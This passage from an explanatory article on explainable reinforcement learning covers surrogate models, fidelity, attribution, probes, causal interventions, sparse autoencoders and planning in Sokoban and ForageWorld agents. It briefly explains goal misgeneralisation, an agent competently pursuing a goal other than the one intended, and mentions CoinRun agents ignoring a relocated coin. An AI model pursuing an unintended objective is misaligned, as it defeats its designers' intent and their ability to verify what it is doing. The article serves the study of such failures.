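# Explaining reinforcement learning agents through interpretable models of their policies and objectives

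## What does it mean to explain a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. Engineers have applied it to games and robots, among other uses. What the agent learns is usually stored in a neural network, a long series of calculations with many adjustable numbers, and a person can't tell from reading those numbers why the agent acts as it does. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain why. One of its main strategies is to build a simpler model of the agent, check that the model matches the agent, and use it to answer people's questions.

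### Rewards, values and a fork in the road

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The standard mathematical description of this interaction is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a function that gives the reward. The agent starts training without either function and has to learn by acting which choices lead to more reward.

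The agent's *policy*, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward it collects in an episode. Designers often discount the return, shrinking each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. In every state, an optimal agent chooses an action with the highest achievable value.

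Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The short route reaches the goal in 3 steps but runs beside lava, and on the last step the agent falls in with probability p. The long route takes 7 steps and is safe. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −1 for every step, and −20 for falling into the lava, which ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. The risk p varies between episodes, and its current value is part of the state the agent observes at the fork.

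On the short route the agent gets through with probability 1 − p and collects 10 − 3 = 7. With probability p it pays for its 3 steps and for the lava, which makes −23. So:

Q(fork, short) = 7(1 − p) − 23p = 7 − 30p

Q(fork, long) = 10 − 7 = 3

The 30 combines the missed goal reward of 10 and the lava penalty of 20. The short route is better when 7 − 30p is more than 3, that is, when p is below 4/30, or about 0.133. It is worth 5.5 at p = 0.05, 4 at p = 0.10, and only 1 at p = 0.20. The state value of the fork depends on the agent's policy. An agent that always takes the long route has V(fork) = 3 whatever the risk, while an optimal agent facing p = 0.05 has V(fork) = 5.5.

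The fork is a simplified variant of cliff walking, a textbook exercise on a 4-by-12 grid. According to R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP*, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for falling off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start.

### Why the network does not explain itself

The optimal policy for the fork fits in one sentence, but most tasks are larger. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out that when the state space is large or continuous, designers cannot store the policy or the action values exactly, so they approximate them, most commonly with neural networks. Such a network turns the numbers that describe a state into an action through layers of weighted sums, and no weight is labelled "lava". A reader could redo the whole calculation by hand and still not know whether the choice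 depended on the risk or on something that merely accompanied the risk in training.

Seeing the network's action values would not fully explain its choice. Suppose that at p = 0.10 the network outputs 4 for the short route and 3 for the long one. These values show which action the agent prefers, but the reasons lie in the expression 7 − 30p, which combines the saved steps with the weighted risk, and the network outputs only the 4. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) describes the same obstacle for ordinary planning software. Explaining a decision there means showing why the chosen action has the highest expected utility, but people have poor intuitions about the probability of events several steps away, and the utilities mostly express preferences between states rather than anything tangible like money or time.

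An explanation can also address the agent's objective, meaning the goal its behaviour is actually directed at. This may differ from the reward the agent was trained on. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. Neither high training scores nor inspecting the reward function can rule this out.

### From planning software to neural networks

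Attempts to explain sequential decisions predate the current wave of deep learning. Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) wrote *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* with power plant operators in mind. In an emergency, these operators must absorb a lot of information before they can correct the fault. According to Khan and colleagues, the approach considers the variables that determine the value, finds the one that the recommended action affects most, and reports it in a ready-made sentence.

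Khan and colleagues wanted explanations that prove the recommended action is the best one. They wrote the expected return as a sum of terms, where each term is the reward for some kind of situation multiplied by how often the agent can expect to reach it. They then kept the smallest set of terms that still proves the action is best, even if every omitted term takes its worst possible value. In one test case, a system that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, the full sum had up to 19 terms, but 6 or fewer were enough in all 382 starting states that they generated. The method requires a complete MDP whose variables have meaningful names, and a network trained by reinforcement learning comes with no such description of its own workings.

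Interest in explaining these networks grew after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Milani and colleagues trace the rise of the field to this programme. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven development teams and two problem areas, including autonomous systems that learn by reinforcement. DARPA planned to combine an explainable model with an interface that could answer users' questions, such as "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The literature has since become large. Milani and colleagues reviewed a sample of 49 papers, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250, selected up to 2024.

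### Inspect, model, explain, evaluate

Explaining an agent through a model of it takes four stages. Researchers first inspect the agent by recording what it does in many states and, where they have access, the activity inside its network. They use these records to build a model of what the agent responds to, what it does, or what it pursues. They then write an *explanation function*, a procedure that takes the model and a question and returns an answer for a person. Finally, they evaluate whether the answer is true of the agent and whether it helps people.

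CAMEL, a system from Charles River Analytics in the DARPA programme, followed most of this sequence. It searches a network's internal representation for user-defined concepts, runs experiments that include or remove each one, and builds a causal model from the effects. It then presents its inferences to the user as a narrative. Gunning and Aha report a demonstration on the Atari game Amidar.

We can use the three kinds of model to answer different questions about an agent's choice at the fork. Suppose a trained agent goes the short way whenever p is below 0.10 and the long way otherwise, which makes it somewhat more cautious than the optimal agent, but nobody knows this yet.

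| What the model describes | A question about the fork | An answer from the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent responds to | Does the risk affect its choice at all? | Yes: changing p can change the route, and changing the colour of the floor cannot. |
| Its policy | Which way will it go at p = 0.12? | The long way, because it switches at 0.10. |
| Its objective | Why does it turn down a risk worth taking? | It acts as if lava cost 30 instead of 20. |

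The figure of 30 in the last row is the lava penalty implied by a switch at p = 0.10. If the penalty is L, the short route is worth 7 − (10 + L)p, which equals 3 when p = 4/(10 + L). Setting p = 0.10 gives L = 30. But the agent would switch at the same point if it used the correct lava penalty and a step penalty of only 0.75, so even a perfect model of the policy can leave the objective undetermined.

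The policy model in the middle row is often a *surrogate model*, a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that researchers fit to imitate the agent's choices. They usually measure its success by *fidelity*, the share of tested states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. Suppose a researcher assumes that the agent is optimal, adopts the surrogate "short if p is below 0.133", and tests it at the twenty values 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.20. The surrogate and the agent disagree at 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, so fidelity is 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. This figure depends on which states the researcher tests, so it means little without a list of them. If the researcher had tested only the values up to 0.05, the same wrong surrogate would have scored 100 per cent.

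The model given to an explanation function limits what it can return. For example, a user might ask why the agent takes the long route when p = 0.12. With the surrogate "short if p is below 0.10", the function can compute only that 0.12 is above the threshold. With the model of the objective, where L = 30, it can compute that the short route saves steps worth 4 but carries an expected loss of 40 × 0.12 = 4.8. If it used the official lava cost of 20 instead, the expected loss would be 3.6, and the calculation would favor the short route, which the agent did not take.

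Some authors define an explanation more narrowly. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) treats a complete explanation of a policy as a standalone, human-readable function, in practice a decision tree. Its contrastive version refers the user to a policy they already know and describes only where the agent acts differently. For someone who would always go the long way, a contrastive explanation of the cautious agent needs only one line, about risks below 0.10.

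### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

Designers can avoid part of the problem by training an agent whose policy people can read. At the fork, they could have the agent learn only a threshold t in the rule "short if p is below t". The rule would then be the policy itself, so its fidelity would not be in question. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly, against 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one. *Interpretable by Design* (2025) criticizes methods that explain a finished agent *post hoc* for trying to extract information from architectures that were not designed for extraction. Milani and colleagues add that a surrogate may reach reasonable fidelity and performance, but the reader then understands the approximation and not the original policy.

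The reasons for explaining an agent after it has been trained are mostly practical. The agents that people want explained already exist, and many of them are neural networks because networks perform well. Gunning and Aha draw a curve on which the best-performing methods are the hardest to explain, though they call their graph notional and it plots no measurements. A readable format also doesn't guarantee that people can understand an agent. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Glanois and colleagues observe that a person may be unable to follow a very deep decision tree but may well be able to simulate a network with only a few hidden units.

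### One decision, or the whole strategy

A *local* explanation covers a single choice, such as why the agent just went left, while a *global* explanation covers the whole policy. *STACHE* (2025) is a recent local method. For one decision, it computes the surrounding region of states in which the action stays the same and the nearest states in which the action changes. For the cautious agent at p = 0.08, the region runs from 0 up to, but not including, 0.10, where the action changes. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Topin and Veloso first grouped similar states into the nodes of a graph that covers the whole policy, then used the graph to explain the agent's behavior in particular states.

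Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions, which is odd because reinforcement learning is about sequential decisions. Saulières suspects that research on image and text classifiers, which have no sequences of actions to explain, influenced the field. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) instead sorts methods by whether they deal with input features, important states, training data or the learned model. Methods in the same category can still be global or local. For example, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two methods that look for critical moments, EDGE across the whole policy and AIRS in a single given run.

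### True of the agent, or convincing to the reader

An explanation can be persuasive but false. Another agent at the fork might have been trained where low-risk paths always had a grey floor, so that its network responds to the grey and ignores p. Most people would accept the explanation "It took the short route because the risk was low", which fits every training episode. But it is false, because the agent would also take a grey path with p = 0.5. Milani and colleagues warn against such rationalisations, which sound plausible and increase trust but have no connection to how the agent decides. A printout of all the network's weights has the opposite problem, because it is accurate but doesn't help anyone understand the agent.

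The two properties therefore need separate tests. Khan and colleagues could prove that their explanations justified the recommended action within the MDP. They also showed explanations to 37 students who were choosing courses. The students judged the system's explanations accurate in 84 of 111 cases, and the explanations changed their minds in 9 of the 26 cases where they had at first disagreed with the recommendation. These figures describe how the students reacted, and they might have been similar even if the explanations had been wrong.

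Researchers disagree about which test deserves more effort. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing explanation methods, concentrates on fidelity and stability, partly because people favour simple explanations and relying heavily on their ratings may reward persuasiveness. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, see a larger gap in testing with people. Saulières's figures support them, since only 55 of 238 papers squarely within the field included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers also distrust ratings, which they think reveal users' opinions but little about practical value. They would rather measure what people can do with an explanation, for instance whether it helps them debug the agent.

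## What can be read from an agent's internal representations?

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, its *activations*, to the next. A *representation* is a pattern in these activations that carries information about the state, a plan or a goal. Researchers record the activations at every step and search them for such patterns. A pattern that tracks the risk of lava would help researchers model what the agent responds to, and one that encodes its next ten moves would help them model its policy. But a network can carry information that it never uses, so researchers also have to change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

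### Splitting the value estimate among activations

Many agents' networks have two outputs: one chooses the action and the other estimates the state value V. *Attribution* divides an output among the activations of an earlier layer. A crude way to do this is to multiply each activation by the slope of the output, meaning how fast the output would change if the activation grew a little. This goes wrong where the output levels off. Suppose that an optimal agent at the fork has one activation, a, that equals the risk p, and that its value output is

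V = max(3, 7 − 30a)

At p = 0.20 the agent takes the long route and V is 3. A slight change in the risk would not change V, so the slope is zero. The crude method therefore attributes none of the result to the risk, even though V would be 7 without any risk.

*Integrated gradients* solves this by adding up the slopes along a path from a reference point, usually the point where all activations are zero, to the actual activations. The share of activation aᵢ is

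aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

where α scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual values. In the example the slope is −30 until the activation reaches 0.133 and zero after that, so the risk receives −30 × 0.133 = −4, which is exactly the drop from 7 to 3. The shares of all the activations in a layer always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the reference point. For a value output, a positive share is good news about the expected return and a negative share is bad news.

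The shares can still mislead when two things tend to appear together. If a coin and a long wall both mark the end of a level, a network can add 1 point to its estimate for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. When both appear, the estimate rises by 2 points either way, but the wall looks unfavorable in the second network.

Attribution also leaves a lot of numbers to look at. A layer that processes images may have dozens of *channels*, each of which responds to one small pattern wherever it appears in the image. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) condenses the channels into a few groups. Researchers put the activations into a table X, with a row for each image position and a column for each channel, and search for two smaller tables W and H, without negative entries, such that X ≈ WH. Each row of H is a fixed mixture of channels, and W gives the strength of each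 mixture at each position. Since the mixtures can only add up and not cancel out, they often correspond to separate parts of the image. People have to label each mixture themselves by looking at the image patches where it responds most strongly.

### Object detectors in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers used both methods on an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The network received one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and had no memory. Only the coin earned a reward, so the value output amounted to a slightly discounted probability of finishing the level.

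The researchers applied NMF to the attributions instead of the raw activations to find channels that affect the value, not just channels that respond strongly. They put positive and negative attributions in separate rows because NMF can't handle negative numbers. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns, they found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the edges of platforms. The other layers were much harder to interpret. The researchers had made interpretation easier by cutting the number of convolutional layers from twelve to five, which concentrated the object features in one place.

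The researchers used the labelled features to diagnose errors in the value estimate. They searched for steps where events turned out much better or worse than estimated. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's own crouching figure against a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

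These findings concern the value output, and in an agent of this kind a different output chooses the actions. To test whether the features mattered for behaviour, the researchers edited the network's weights. If v is the direction of the buzzsaw feature among the channels, the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes the part of any activation pattern that lies along v. Multiplying the next layer's weights by P cuts that layer off from the feature. The researchers ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

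| Version of the agent or game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit raised failures from buzzsaws about 34-fold and left other failures unchanged, which is strong evidence that the label is right and that the agent uses the feature. The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised failures by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised them by 12.4, or 39% as much. Repeating the edit increased that share to about 50% before other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws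 that the analysis missed. A feature for coins also doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the coin. Other CoinRun agents have ignored a coin that experimenters moved.

### The diversity hypothesis

The readable layer represented objects, whose positions CoinRun varies from level to level. The layers that represented finer details or more abstract properties were hard to read, and the game varies little at those levels, with only a handful of visual patterns and a few fixed rules. The researchers therefore proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network will usually form readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training varies enough at that level. They reasoned that a network trained on few situations can memorise them and never needs features that work in general.

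To test this, they varied the number of training levels, using seven different numbers and training two networks for each. Two of the researchers independently rated eight features from each network. For each number of training levels, the table gives the average completion rate on new levels and the average and range of the four ratings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of ratings |
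|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96% |

Interpretability and performance on new levels both rise with the number of training levels, mostly between 1,000 and 10,000. In one network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised the number of steps left, and the features picked out irrelevant background objects.

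The ratings are rough, though. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The raters did not know how many levels a network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smooth the value curve was, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. The researchers called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also did not expect the "if" half to hold strictly, since a feature must be relevant to the task as well as varied in training.

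### Why a successful probe is not enough

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a quantity from the network's activations. The researcher chooses the quantity in advance, whereas NMF finds patterns that people name afterwards. A linear probe computes a score lₖ = wₖ · g for each possible answer k, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights, and returns the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep probes this simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself rather than read it from the activations. For the same reason, they often train a second probe on the raw observation. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network has already done part of the computation needed to predict the quantity.

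A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the agent may not use it. Suppose the agent at the fork trained where low-risk paths always had a grey floor. One of its activations equals the risk p, another is 1 for a grey floor and 0 otherwise, and the later layers use only the floor activation. A probe can predict perfectly from the first activation whether the risk is below 0.10, yet changing that activation would never change the route. The probe could also rely on the floor activation, or on a mixture of both, because the floor colour always matches the risk level in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, says such unused information may be "leftover" from earlier processing.

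Researchers have found the same gap in real networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed experiments that removed a property from a language network's activations by repeatedly training a probe and deleting the direction it relied on. Removing a property that probes predicted well did not always affect the network's performance much. Probes can also miss information that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations that belonged to the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

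A *causal intervention* directly tests whether an agent uses the information in its representations. The researcher changes an activation or weight and observes whether behaviour changes as predicted. For example, the cautious agent takes the short route when p is below 0.10. The researcher could leave the actual risk at 0.05 but set the risk activation to 0.15. If the agent now takes the long route, its choice depends on that activation. Other interventions set activations to zero or to their average (*ablation*), replace them with activations from another episode (*patching*), or add a probe's direction to them (*steering*).

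Ablation, or removing part of a network, can show that an agent needs that part but may not show what it is for. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Atari agents whose image-processing layers kept their random initial weights. In the next layer, some Pong agents used only one to three of 64 neurons, and removing the active neurons reduced play to the level of random moves. Since almost nothing else in that layer was active, the ablation removed nearly all of the agent's information about the screen, so it does not reveal what those neurons represent.

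*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two other ways an intervention can fail. It can be incomplete, leaving some of the target information behind, or unselective, damaging other information that correlates with the target. The buzzsaw edit in CoinRun was incomplete. The edit for left-moving enemies may have been somewhat unselective, since failures from right-moving enemies rose from 0.12% to 0.97%, but this might also have happened because CoinRun's enemies can change direction.

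### Finding a plan in a Sokoban agent

Researchers have combined probes and interventions most thoroughly in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull, so one bad push may make the level unsolvable. The agent they studied is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with memory. Its three layers run three times before every move, and each run is called a *tick*. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. The agent is *model-free*, meaning nobody gave it a model of the game for simulating moves. It still solves more levels if it has extra time before the first move, which made people suspect that it had learned to plan.

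In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. To look for such sequences, they defined two quantities for every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could be "never". The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers took them from completed episodes.

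Their probes used only the 32 activations at a single square, with 160 weights in all, and predicted both quantities far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

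The paths took shape over several ticks. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often at the same time, and in some levels a longer route replaced an obvious but blocked one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. They count the abandoned routes as signs of evaluation, but this evidence is weaker than the rest because it consists of selected examples.

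To test the third condition, they built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction of travel at the start of the long route. In 200 levels about the agent's own path, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In 200 levels about the path of a box, it worked in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the first, second and third layers. Disturbing the network with random directions of similar size also changed the route, but only about 30% of the time in most of these tests.

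These levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on a DRC agent in difficult levels. They used a more precise edit. If h is the list of activations, w the probe's weights and α the score they wanted the probe to give, they computed

h′ = h + w × max(0, α − h·w) / ‖w‖²

which is the smallest change that raises the score to α. They then measured how often the agent's action changed accordingly. The last column counts an edit as successful if it could produce any of the alternative moves, since the agent often resisted moves that would have trapped a box.

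| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action, average | Edits that changed the action, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing the agent's internal representations along it almost never changes what the agent does, which is the grey-floor problem in a trained agent.

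The agent-direction results look very different from the success rates of 90% and more in the simple levels, but the experiments also differed in several respects. Bush and colleagues edited several squares, repeated the edit at every step and checked only whether the agent eventually took the long route. Editing one square of a hard level, by contrast, leaves contradictory information about the plan on all the other squares.

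### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

A probe can show that a plan exists without explaining how the network arrives at it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the computation through the weights of one DRC network. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and often didn't need probes. In 20 channels, a high activation on a square means that a box will leave that square in the channel's direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the *path channels*. Some hold moves for roughly the next 10 steps and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can represent plans in which two boxes pass through the same square at different times.

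They then erased what each group of channels had stored from earlier ticks. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, and performance still fell by 41.3%. In a separate test, rewriting the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases. Rewriting the agent's own channels redirected it in only 53.2%, because these matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but this was still more than the 20.7% with the earlier probe. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes did worse because some of their weight was on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

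The plan grows through *plan extension kernels*, small sets of weights that copy an activation from one square to the next. If a box is at square 0 of a corridor and its target is at square 5, the box has to move right from squares 0 through 4. In an idealised version of the process, the input layers first activate the "box right" channel at square 0, where the box stands, and at square 4, next to the target. The kernels then extend the path forward to square 1 and backward to square 3, and on the next pass both ends meet at square 2. Other kernels add turns to the plan by copying the activation into the channel for a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so the plan continues straight where it can.

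Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop the path from growing through them. The same kernels also carry the negative values back along the path and erase it, a form of backtracking that allows an alternative to emerge. The researchers tested this by making the negative values positive. In one level, the plan then ran through a wall. Across transitions from 512 levels, the change prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones.

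If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until only the stronger one remains active. Removing the connections between two such channels left both routes active. Finally, a few channels extract the next move from the plan and spread it across the board, where the output layers use it. Rewriting these channels changed the action in at least 99% of cases.

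This account of the mechanism yields predictions that would be hard to get from behaviour. The agent usually takes the shortest path because short paths connect first. Its activations don't encode path length, even though its training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues inserted two unfinished plans into the network, one for a path of 13 squares and one for a path of 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

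They also used the mechanism to fix a failure. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards and couldn't solve a zigzag level larger than 15 by 15, because the plan faded as it grew. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve versions up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could trap the plan in a loop.

Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to search, meaning that the agent generates several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, partly because they couldn't find a representation of each plan's value. The later work did find competing routes and a way of choosing between them. The strength of a route's activation works somewhat like a value, but it depends on timing and built-in biases between directions rather than on an estimate of the return.

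Much of the network is still unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. They can't say how or when the agent switches between boxes, which it sometimes does mid-plan to save steps. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Even the labelled channels only partly match their labels. A linear formula based on the board and the agent's future moves correlates at 66% with the box channels and 51% with the agent channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because the formula misses rejected plans and plans that are still forming.

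The same main components appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. It is unknown whether other architectures would learn the mechanism or whether it would appear in other games.

### Sparse autoencoders: features without labels

Reading the Sokoban network was easier because single channels stood for single directions. In most networks one quantity spreads over many activations and one activation mixes many quantities. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains the mixing by the fact that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has activations. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them again. It is a small second network that turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features z, and then reconstructs the activations from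 z. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute strengths, and λ sets the price of using them. If λ is 0.1, a feature with strength 2 costs 0.2, so it is only worth using if it reduces the squared reconstruction error by more than that. Most features therefore stay at zero most of the time, and those that remain often correspond to something recognisable.

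*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the result as a set of linear probes with labels that are not yet known. These probes can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to work out what each feature means, and the set may be incomplete.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent puts nine objects into four buckets and learns after each move only whether the game accepted it. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket each shape belongs in, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. The agent typically starts with a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects that move.

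Tan and colleagues added a third term to the loss, which rewarded features that let a linear formula reconstruct the agent's preferences among actions. One of the resulting features was active on opening moves that put a circle in bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected from a guess between two rules.

The researchers also looked for features that matched the chosen shape or bucket at least 80% of the time when active. For buckets, at least one such feature was active in every relevant decision. But when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time, because the features' false positives add up. For shapes, at least one such feature was active in 79% of the relevant decisions, and when any feature in a shape's group was active, the agent had chosen that shape 72% of the time. The loss already favoured features that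 predict the action, so some would be expected to track the chosen bucket. Tan and colleagues did not edit the features during play, so they have shown that the features match the agent's strategy but not that the agent relies on them. They restrict their main conclusion to this two-rule game.

Researchers have done similar work on chess programs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes studies that used sparse autoencoders to recover the positions of pieces. It also describes one that compared features in strong and weak lines of play by Leela Chess Zero, a grandmaster-level program. Other researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

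Sparse autoencoders can also help explain why probes fail as causal tools. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a network's activations into features and compared the features a probe relied on with the features the network's output was sensitive to. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. This fits the Sokoban result, where probes mixed channels that carry the plan with channels that only correlate with it.

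### Memory and planning in ForageWorld

Unlike Sokoban, a planning puzzle that shows the whole board, ForageWorld shows the agent only a 9-by-11 window of a 96-by-96 world. In this survival game, the agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food grows in patches that run out and slowly refill, so remembering where they are helps the agent. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents with a memory of 512 units. The agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, and later travelled more directly between patches they had already found.

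The researchers fitted a regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents to find out how the agents chose a patch. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, the game's food, and they tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. The patches were usually out of sight, so the agents must have remembered some of this information, and agents without memory did much worse. The regression explains only a modest part of the choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.12 (a measure of fit that is zero for a useless model). It also leaves out distance. Recently visited patches are probably closer on average, which may explain part of the agents' preference for them.

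In a later account of the work under the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) note that an agent walking towards food might be following a planned route, deciding at each step from memory, or applying a simple rule, so behaviour alone can't show whether the agents plan. They therefore trained linear probes to predict an agent's past and future positions from its current memory state. The probes beat a baseline based on average movement for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future, and the same probe worked across different worlds. The researchers take this as a sign of planning.

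The evidence for planning is weaker here than in Sokoban. During training, the researchers also rewarded the network for predicting its own current position relative to the start. Without this extra objective, the probes did no better than chance, so the agents did not develop the readable map from the survival reward alone. An agent's future position can also be predictable without a plan. If an agent far from the centre usually heads back, its present location roughly predicts where it will be in 50 steps. Researchers could test for a plan by editing the predicted future position in the memory state and checking whether the agent goes somewhere else. The Sokoban researchers did this with routes, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not run such a test.

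Researchers can also change what the agent observes instead of its activations. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed one detail at a time in states from Crafter, another survival game, and recorded how an agent's value estimate responded. They conclude that after long training the estimate reflects an implicit model of how the game works. The experiment shows what the estimate depends on, but not which activations carry the information. As in CoinRun, the value estimate doesn't choose the agent's actions, so the policy may respond to different details.

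## How can one model what an agent responds to?

A *response model* describes how an agent's action or value estimate changes when features of its input change. Researchers can build one without inspecting the network's internals, by changing the input, running the agent again and comparing the outputs. Choosing changes that make the comparison meaningful is harder, because the network produces an output even for situations that could never occur.

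### Blurring parts of the screen

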